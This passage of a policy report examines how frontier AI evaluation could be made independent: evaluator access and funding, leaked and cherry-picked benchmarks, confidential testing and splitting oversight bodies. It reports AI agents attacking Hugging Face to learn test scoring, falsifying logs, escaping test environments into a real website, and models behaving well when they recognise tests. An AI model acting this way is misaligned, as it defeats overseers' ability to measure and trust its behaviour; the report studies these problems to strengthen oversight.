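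Critics mostly object to the limits on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside an approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing required "employee-equivalent access", because tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

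OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It had no legal obligation to sign any of these agreements. Still, calling the access employee-like is misleading when assessors need permission to talk to most employees. OpenAI will also decide whether to invite Apollo back when its four months end.

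In September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and NPR points out that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. METR, by contrast, takes no fee from OpenAI but has less access. An evaluator needs both access and financial independence, and neither company has yet arranged for one to have both.

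### Three dismissals

An evaluator also depends on the developer's employees being willing to tell it where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak thought they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the company had told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of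 speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also refers to a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter, without saying what it was. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

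Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to fire people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons for keeping the evidence private. But the same conversation could be described as "mishandling information" or as "talking to METR". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Whatever OpenAI's motives, an employee who isn't sure what she may tell an evaluator will probably say as little as possible.

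The approved lists in the November agreements might help a little, because the people on them know they may talk. A written rule protecting good-faith answers to an evaluator's questions would be better, with an outside person to settle disputes about what was confidential. The evaluator would still have to keep any secrets it heard. OpenAI's November protocols include a procedure for resolving disputes, which could be a starting point if it covered employees as well as assessors.

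### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy would be to ban payment that depends on the result. California's SB 813 makes a conflict of interest a ground for suspending a designated organisation, and a fee for a favourable report would be a clear conflict. But a ban would change little at OpenAI, which says it already never makes payment depend on the results. The more common pressure is the hope of future work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government licensing of evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". A ban would also need to be worded so that it still allows bonuses for accuracy like those in Gujarat.

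If developers paid a levy into a common fund, they would no longer pay their evaluators directly. The audits priced in the previous section would cost each of five laboratories between $2.2 million and $3.4 million a year, which they could easily afford. But a levy needs a law, and the companies would lobby over the rate and over who has to pay. The fund would also lose a fifth of its income if one of the five stopped training frontier models or moved abroad.

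A pooled fund could start without legislation. Anthropic says that money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and METR's $71 million suggests that some donors are willing to pay. But contributors can leave a voluntary fund, and a large contributor might expect a say in who gets grants. A fund also leaves the other five questions unanswered. For example, METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI still decided how long it could stay.

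Random assignment addresses the problem of who appoints the evaluator, but evaluators have different specialties. A laboratory that tests for biological weapons can't do Goodfire's work on model internals. A public body could instead keep a shortlist of three or four qualified evaluators for each subject and draw one at random for each job, excluding any with a conflict of interest, as Accenture would have at Anthropic. The developer would have to show its secrets to more people, so the body would have to vet everyone on the list in advance. It should also set a minimum number of working days, because random selection helps little if the evaluator has only four days.

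The EU already has a scientific panel of experts that developers did not choose. The panel has had 60 members since June 2026, with no more than three from any one country. It can warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The Next Web notes that nobody has settled who would pay for the computing used in an investigation.

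Rotation limits how long an evaluator can stay with one client. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, perhaps because each new auditor also wanted a reputation for leniency. In AI, each new team would need weeks to learn how a company's systems work.

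Cooling-off periods stop evaluators from going easy on a company that might soon hire them. California's legislature removed a 12-month cooling-off rule from AB 1405, but OpenAI's November protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, because few people have the right skills and many of those who do have worked at a frontier developer or would like to. A ban on moving in either direction between developers and evaluators could leave evaluators with no staff who have seen a large training run. A narrower rule would let people move but bar them for a year from assessing a former employer or joining a company they have just assessed. This rule would be more secure in a statute than in a contract, because California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from changing jobs.

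## Keeping the model and its evaluation apart

An evaluator with its own money and staff can still get a misleading result, because the developer may have trained the model on the test questions or the model may behave well only because it detects the test. To prevent this, an evaluator would ideally publish its own report, keep its questions out of the training data, make the test look exactly like real use, analyse the results with software unrelated to the model, and run the test where the model can't reach real systems. A good contract can secure separate publication, but the other four measures are only partly achievable, and some conflict with each other.

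### Who publishes the findings

An outside evaluator's findings may appear in the developer's system card or in the evaluator's own report. In a system card, the developer chooses which findings to mention and how to describe them. NPR notes that the cards can include very little about how evaluators reached their results. Evaluators who write their own reports can describe their methods and say where they disagree with the developer. Those who follow the AEF-1 standard also answer a list of questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest, as SecureBio did when it disclosed how little time it had with GPT-6 Astra.

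A separate report may still be incomplete. The confidentiality terms that OpenAI published in 2025 apply to each unreleased version of a model, even if it has released another version. Evaluators often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, that the public will never get. Results from these versions can therefore stay confidential long after the launch, although they may reveal the most about what a thief could do with the weights.

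METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows how much influence a developer can have over a separate publication. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. They state at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model behind the attack. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell how the emphasis changed.

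OpenAI also wrote its own report on the attack, which the investigators did not see in advance or check. Two reports by different people are more useful than a joint one because readers can look for contradictions between them.

A developer can also report outside advice fairly in its own documents. When outside reviewers examined OpenAI's methods for estimating the worst misuse of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, the company recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, and every system card could include a similar record.

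Independent checks seem to be rare in published safety research as well. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. One person classified all the papers in this pilot, and Navaie estimates that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

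### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers have widely used to measure coding ability. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects, and the model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. But the issues and the human programmers' fixes are on the public internet, where AI developers collect training data.

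OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark, which the company itself compiled in 2024. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact problem details for some of the problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

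The audit also found that many of the problems were unfair. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining seven had other flaws.

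OpenAI audited only problems that models had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, so a model that hadn't been trained on the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a feature from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the problem description didn't explicitly mention.

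OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the set, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed". OpenAI recommends that experts write new problems in private and that anyone who posts test questions online protect them with a password. It also recommends canary strings, unique sequences of characters that evaluators put in test files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. A canary string works only if the developer looks for it and nobody has copied the questions without it.

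### Choosing the best score

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result can get an inflated score, even without seeing any questions in advance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found developers doing this on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models. A visitor types in a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model.

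The researchers combined data from several sources on about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let some developers test several private versions at once and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference was luck. With margins like these, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Versions that differ give the developer a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between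 them. The paper's simulations of the advantage are inconsistent about its size, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Developers can also train for the kind of question visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

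Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they began the study because they thought the site was treating one of those models unfairly. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it. They recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions each developer can have at a time, for example to three. Certifiers need a similar rule. If a model fails a safety test and a slightly different version passes, the certificate should mention both attempts.

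### Hidden questions and secure hardware

The usual protection against leaks is a hidden test set. The evaluator writes new questions, keeps them on its own computers and tells the developer only the score. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to the questions beforehand, so that it can later prove it didn't change them after seeing the answers. It should also write the questions well in advance, because outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release, according to one who spoke to NPR.

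Evaluators often use a model through the developer's service, which lets the developer record every question. Singh and colleagues point out that developers that connect their own service to Chatbot Arena can collect all the requests their models receive. OpenAI says it gives evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't keep their questions, but an evaluator can't easily check this.

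Keeping test questions secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, fewer engineers would have seen its flawed tests. A sensible compromise is to show hidden questions to a few outside reviewers before use and publish them once a new set replaces them. Questions about weapons would have to stay secret.

A trusted execution environment, the protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, could keep the weights and the questions secret from each other. The test would work like this:

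1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs only the score.
2. Each checks the hardware's signed digest to confirm that it is running that program and nothing else.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, with keys that only the protected hardware can use.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

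Confidential testing hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. Both still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and carefully inspect the evaluation program, since it could hide information about the weights in its output. Early trials used only small models, whereas a frontier model runs on many chips at once.

The method suits a fixed list of questions with clear answers. It is much less suitable for exploring an unfamiliar model, because an evaluator who sees only a score can't follow up on a strange answer. The program could let the evaluator read the answers too, but a developer might then worry about what those answers reveal.

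### Models that recognise a test

Even a model that has never seen the questions may be able to tell that it is being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as those that check whether a model lies or breaks rules when it could benefit. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass and then misbehave in use.

Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often they mention being tested. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study with OpenAI, compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The share of test samples in which the model wrote that it was being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

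In the same study, researchers trained o3 not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across the tests, but mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers also showed that reasoning about being evaluated makes o3 less likely to act covertly, so part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, one of the researchers adds that such reasoning became more common even though they had removed examples of it from the training material.

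OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, says that the experimental run was part of o3's own training. The increase from 2% to 20.6% was on tests of behaviour. On tests of ability, the model never said that its alignment was being tested. But on both kinds of test it reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored, and newer models have shown the same trend.

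A fall in these mentions wouldn't prove that the problem was gone. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, reasoning about grading or monitoring fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of that run and the released o3. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down the bad ones.

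Later measurements suggest that newer models are better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

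These scores aren't comparable with the 20.6%, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, while Apollo Research counted unprompted remarks. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. They cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of unprompted remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic.

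Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well in those. It must then misbehave in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. If those tests resemble real use, the published figure of 1% is only a fifth of the rate in real use.

One remedy is to build tests from real conversations by replacing the original model's last reply with one from the new model. This makes the test more realistic but may not remove every clue. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, and the models judging the transcripts still reacted differently depending on which company's model had written the original.

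Another approach is to look inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found internal signals related to test awareness, changed them and saw the model's behaviour change. This is promising, but it requires access to the weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now pretty strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue very long-term goals. But no evaluator can rule out that a frontier model can recognise a test. An honest certifier would report how often the model mentioned being tested and treat good behaviour in those cases as weak evidence.

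### Using a related model to analyse the results

Some investigations produce more text than people can read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

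GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for the investigators, had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased internal model. The analysis came to more than a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only some of it by hand.

Besides making the errors that Greenblatt complained about, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made that agent's reasoning seem more innocent than it was. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

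An unrelated model would have made mistakes too, so the errors have little to do with the models being from the same family. There is also slight evidence that models don't automatically favour their own family. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, models from three families judged, on a scale from zero to one, whether transcripts of real use looked like tests. They gave an average of 0.498 to transcripts from their own family and 0.521 to the others. But a model has no obvious reason to be biased on that question, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would report another copy of itself for breaking into a company.

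The investigators could have run another company's open-weight model on computers inside OpenAI, so that no records had to leave the company. That model might have been less capable, but it could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, and people could then have checked the ones on which it disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can also plant a few transcripts with known misconduct and see how many the analysing model finds. If it misses four out of ten, readers will know that it may have missed a similar share of the misconduct in the other transcripts.

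Complete separation may be impossible, because different companies train their models on much of the same text and the models may miss the same problems. But using a model from another family adds little to the cost of the whole investigation, so an evaluator who doesn't use one should explain why.

### Isolating the test from real systems

Evaluators testing whether a model can break into computers often switch off its safeguards to see what it could do without them. The model then has to stay inside the test environment, but in the summer of 2026 models repeatedly got out.

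OpenAI (2026) describes two cases at outside evaluators, both separate from the Hugging Face attack. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute asked agents to attack a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could look for tools as a real attacker would, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use it. The institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models. Its monitoring detected unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

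Irregular, a security testing company, told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The imaginary target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Irregular could have caught its mistake by checking the connection before the test. The institute's case is harder, because its agents had internet access for a good reason. Removing internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, and a model can probably recognise an unrealistic test more easily. Evaluators can fill a closed network with copies of real websites, though they can't copy the whole internet. It makes sense to accept the loss of realism when testing hacking with the safeguards off. A test of whether a model gives honest medical advice can safely be much closer to real use.

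The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking a test of hacking ability. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, rather than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. The test's designers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem. Like the unfair problems in SWE-bench Verified, impossible tasks distort scores, but they also give a capable agent a reason to cheat.

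An evaluator should therefore check that its tasks are solvable, or let agents report that a task is impossible without losing points. It also needs to prevent agents from accessing its own records. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

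### Why evaluators need to get close

Separation cannot be the only goal, because an evaluator who never talked to the developer would learn very little. OpenAI gave some outside testers versions of its models without safeguards so that they could measure the models' underlying abilities. It let others read the models' reasoning, which could reveal signs of deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might not.

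The Hugging Face investigation also improved as OpenAI provided more access. At first the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators could then trace well over 95% of a random sample of messages to agents in their collection. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the data.

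The investigators still couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack, and the agreed scope excluded what in training had caused the behaviour. METR wants future investigations to cover those causes. According to The Decoder, they would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

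Outside evaluators can't always run the tests themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outsiders to review the method because few of them had the equipment to repeat it. In such cases, the evaluator could choose some of the experiments and watch the developer run them.

Developers need to know what went wrong to fix it. An engineer who sees only a score of 80% on a safety test can't tell which requests the model should have refused. But if the evaluator hands over all the questions, the developer can train the model to pass the test without making it safer in general.

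The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the questions at random. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 20% of 400 questions. The evaluator shows the developer the failures from 200 questions and keeps the other 200 secret. After the developer's fix, the model fails 2% of the disclosed questions and 15% of the secret ones. The developer has mostly taught it the disclosed questions, so the certificate should use the 15%. If both rates had fallen to 2%, the fix would probably have generalized. If the evaluator reveals which secret questions the model failed, it needs new ones for the next round.

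### What to separate and what to share

The evaluator should control the test questions, the verdict and the publication of the report. The developer has good reasons to see some of this material, so the timing of its access matters. The following arrangement is a suggestion, not existing practice.

| Material | Who controls it | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Evaluator | The developer sees some of the failures after the first round |
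| Weights | Developer | The evaluator can run the model, with and without safeguards, and study its internals in a secure room |
| Answers and reasoning | Both keep a copy | The developer gets no copy for the questions that stay secret |
| Training records and staff | Developer | The evaluator chooses which records to read and whom to interview |
| Urgent dangers | Whoever finds them | The other side hears immediately |
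| Verdict | Evaluator | The developer sees it only after the evaluator has dated and committed to it |
| Report | Evaluator | The developer can request the removal of secrets and add a reply |

The rule for answers requires either protected hardware or a copy of the model running on the evaluator's own computers. If the evaluator uses the developer's ordinary service instead, it has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the data.

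The evaluator could still correct a verdict dated before the developer saw it. If the developer pointed out a real mistake, the evaluator would publish a second version and explain the change. A developer that only wanted a softer tone could ask for it in its public reply.

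## Dividing the four functions among bodies

A developer and an evaluator can agree on who controls the questions, the weights and the report, but they can't provide an independent register of their own work or an archive that outlasts the developer. One or more other agencies have to do that. If several share the work, each can notice the others' mistakes, but they have to exchange documents, which takes time, and each needs its own experts.

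### Six pairs of functions

Registration and archiving are the easiest functions to separate, because a digest in the register is enough to identify a file in the archive. A body that does both can hide a lost or damaged deposit by editing its register entry, and a thief who breaks in learns both which models are coming and where their weights are. The two functions also need different buildings, since a register must be open to public queries all day, while an archive of secret weights should have few visitors and no network connection.

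Registration and dissemination fit well in the same office. An office that knows which models exist can see which ones lack a system card, whereas a separate publisher would have to ask for a list of models. The main danger is that the office accidentally publishes a confidential filing. It might also delay a public notice to hide that it had accepted a filing late, but fixed publication dates would mostly prevent that.

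A certifier that also runs the register can hide its own errors. If it approves a model and discovers a week later that it tested the wrong version, it can change the entry to match the version it tested. It can also leave out failed attempts, so that a developer that passed once in five tries looks the same as one that passed the first time. A separate registrar has no reason to hide the certifier's errors, but may lack the skill to spot a false filing. If a developer reports 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its logs show 1.2 × 10²⁶, a clerk will see only that the form is complete. The certifier's engineers could compare the form with the logs and report the discrepancy. The registrar would then add a correction without deleting the original entry.

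A certifier that keeps the weights can repeat a test at any time. But after an accident, it would hold the best evidence of its own mistake, and it might falsely tell investigators that the file had become unreadable. If a separate archive keeps the weights, the certifier has to wait for access, and each transfer is another chance for someone to steal them. The two bodies can avoid most transfers by sharing a secure computer room, where the archive's staff control the files and the certifier's staff come in to run tests.

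Archiving and dissemination are one job for system cards and published weights, as librarians would expect. Secret weights, however, need staff who refuse access to nearly everyone, which fits poorly with a publisher's work. If two bodies do the work, the publisher may display a card for a version that the archive never received, so both should record the digest of the same manifest.

Certification and dissemination are probably the riskiest functions to combine, because a body that controls publication can withhold its own findings, by choice or on orders. The American testing centre, CAISI, both tested models and published the results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director in April 2026 after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd asked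 for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Outsiders can't see the centre's current work, though it may still be excellent.

A separate publisher with a legal duty to release every report by a fixed date would make it harder for the government to withhold reports, although the government could still tell the testers not to send any. The publisher might also summarise a technical report badly, so it should publish the certifier's own text.

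### Clinical trials, atomic energy and the 737 MAX

American medicine already divides the work in a similar way. The National Library of Medicine runs a public register of clinical trials, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and journals review and publish papers about the trials.

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published papers. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and they published 11 in a form that Turner's team thought made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. Turner's team could measure this difference only because the FDA had kept a complete file independently of the journals.

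The trial register grew quickly once journals required registration. Leading medical editors announced in 2004 that they would refuse papers on trials not registered in advance. Between May and October 2005, as the rule took effect, the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

Enforcement went much less well. Since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results in the register, generally within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues looked at 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had met the deadline for 41% and had posted nothing for 36%. The library could see who was late, but the FDA held the power to fine them and had not fined anyone. An AI register could easily end up in the same position if another body has to impose its penalties.

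The US Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, came to both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager who ran its other programmes, but both groups still answered to the same commissioners. Critics kept complaining that the agency was too soft on reactor safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection, and a new energy research agency took over development.

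The split did not immediately produce a tough regulator. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the earlier agency. A similar valve failure had occurred at another plant 18 months before the accident, but nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

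In 1974 Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. That precedent supports keeping an AI certifier out of any department whose main job is to help the AI industry grow. People sometimes cite it as an argument for dividing AI oversight further, but it is hardly evidence on whether the certifier may also run a register, because the NRC still licenses reactors, keeps records on them and publishes documents.

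*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would promote AI research and share its benefits, but also develop safeguards and monitor compliance. Combining these roles may be necessary to persuade countries to join, but it would recreate the mix of promotion and regulation that Congress ended in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

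The Boeing 737 MAX is a precedent for letting a developer's own staff certify its product. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 employees on Boeing's payroll who did certification work on the agency's behalf. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who replied said they had at times felt undue pressure. This is strong evidence against letting a developer's own safety team issue certificates, but weaker evidence against using an outside auditor, whose salary and promotion don't depend on the developer.

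The FAA's internal divisions also failed to share information. Boeing had designed the software behind the crashes to push the nose down only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but extended it to low speeds during development. Boeing told the FAA staff assessing the plane's airworthiness about this change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the separate FAA group that decided what airline pilots had to learn. That group found out about the change only after the first crash. If both groups had worked from one dated description of the software, the deception would have been much harder.

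### Four arrangements for AI

The table compares four ways of organising the work, with a row for the power to stop a release. The one-agency column follows ARI's plan, which would let Congress assign the plan's functions to one department or several.

| | Developer does everything | One agency does most of it | EU's AI Office with outside experts | American mix in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
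| Registration | Developer's own log | Agency collects safety frameworks and quarterly filings, but nobody registers each run | Developer notifies the Commission of each model above the threshold | New York registers large developers; nobody registers models or runs |
| Duty to archive weights | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Dissemination | Developer, if it wishes | Developer publishes system cards; agency publishes the frameworks and an annual overview | AI Office receives the full report; the public gets a list of models and sometimes a summary | Developers publish reports under state law; the federal testers have stopped publishing |
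| Certification | Nobody; the developer decides for itself | Agency judges the framework and whether the developer follows it | Nobody; the Commission can evaluate a model case by case | Nobody has to; California's criteria for verifiers are due by 2028, and compulsory audits in Illinois start that year |
| Power to stop a release | Developer | Agency, subject to a court | Commission | Federal officials, by criteria they have not published |

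None of the four arrangements includes archiving. Developers may well keep the weights, and Anthropic has promised to, but under them an investigator would have no guarantee of getting a copy from anyone else.

A developer that performs all four functions could still separate the people who assess risks from those who decide on releases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers had not documented such a separation. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on having a board risk committee explicitly responsible for AI safety, and no other developer scored above 25%.

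The European arrangement assigns responsibility most clearly, because one office receives the notices, the reports and the experts' warnings, but it would still not provide a hospital with a certificate. The American arrangement has many more participants and several gaps between them. For example, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a federal framework for testing whether models can hack, which leaves others to test whether models can help with biological weapons.

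Recent American proposals would fill some of the gaps. A draft called the Great American AI Act would give private auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The federal centre would oversee the auditors with a budget of $100 million a year, but IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that it could not veto a release. Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline divides the work differently. The government's standards institute would write the standards, officials and outside experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance before release, according to MeriTalk.

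Congress could also widen the gaps temporarily. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a plan OpenAI published in June to replace the states' frontier AI laws with federal law. The plan relies on evaluation methods and auditors that don't exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws before they did, developers might have neither the old duties nor working new ones for several years.

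### One release through separate bodies

Suppose a country gives registration and dissemination to one office, archiving to a second body and certification to a third. A regulator writes the rules and can stop a release. A developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 29 days on the 100,000 chips in the earlier examples. All the bodies and deadlines here are invented.

| Date in 2028 | Body responsible | What it does | Document it passes on |
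|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Developer | Describes the planned run, the safety tests and the scores that would stop a release | Confidential notice to the register |
| 12 January | Register office | Makes a dated entry | Registration number to the developer and the certifier |
| 14 February to 14 March | Developer | Trains the model | Signed training record to the certifier |
| 26 April | Developer | Finishes further training and fixes the version for release | Manifest to all the bodies; encrypted weights to the archive |
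| 28 April | Archive | Checks the digest and makes sure that the model runs | Receipt to the register and the certifier |
| 1 May to 9 June | Certifier | Has an evaluator test the model for 30 working days | Commitment to the verdict, to the register |
| 12 to 16 June | Developer | Points out errors and asks for redactions | Comments to the certifier; disputed redactions to the regulator |
| 19 June | Certifier | Signs the certificate | Certificate and report to the register and the regulator |
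| 20 June | Regulator | Checks that nothing is missing | Permission to the developer and the register |
| 21 June | Register office, then developer | The office publishes the card, the report, the certificate and the date of the January notice; the developer releases the model | Public record |

Somebody has to rule on disputed redactions, and Khan points out that OpenAI's plan names nobody to do it. In this example, the regulator has four days, from 16 to 20 June, to read the disputed passages and decide.

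The developer waits 56 days between finalizing the version and releasing it. Testing takes 39 of those days, and deposits, comments and signatures take the other 17. A single agency would still need to give the developer a week to comment, so it might save about a week. The extra week is annoying for a company racing its rivals, but it seems worth accepting so that the registrar, the archive and the certifier can check each other.

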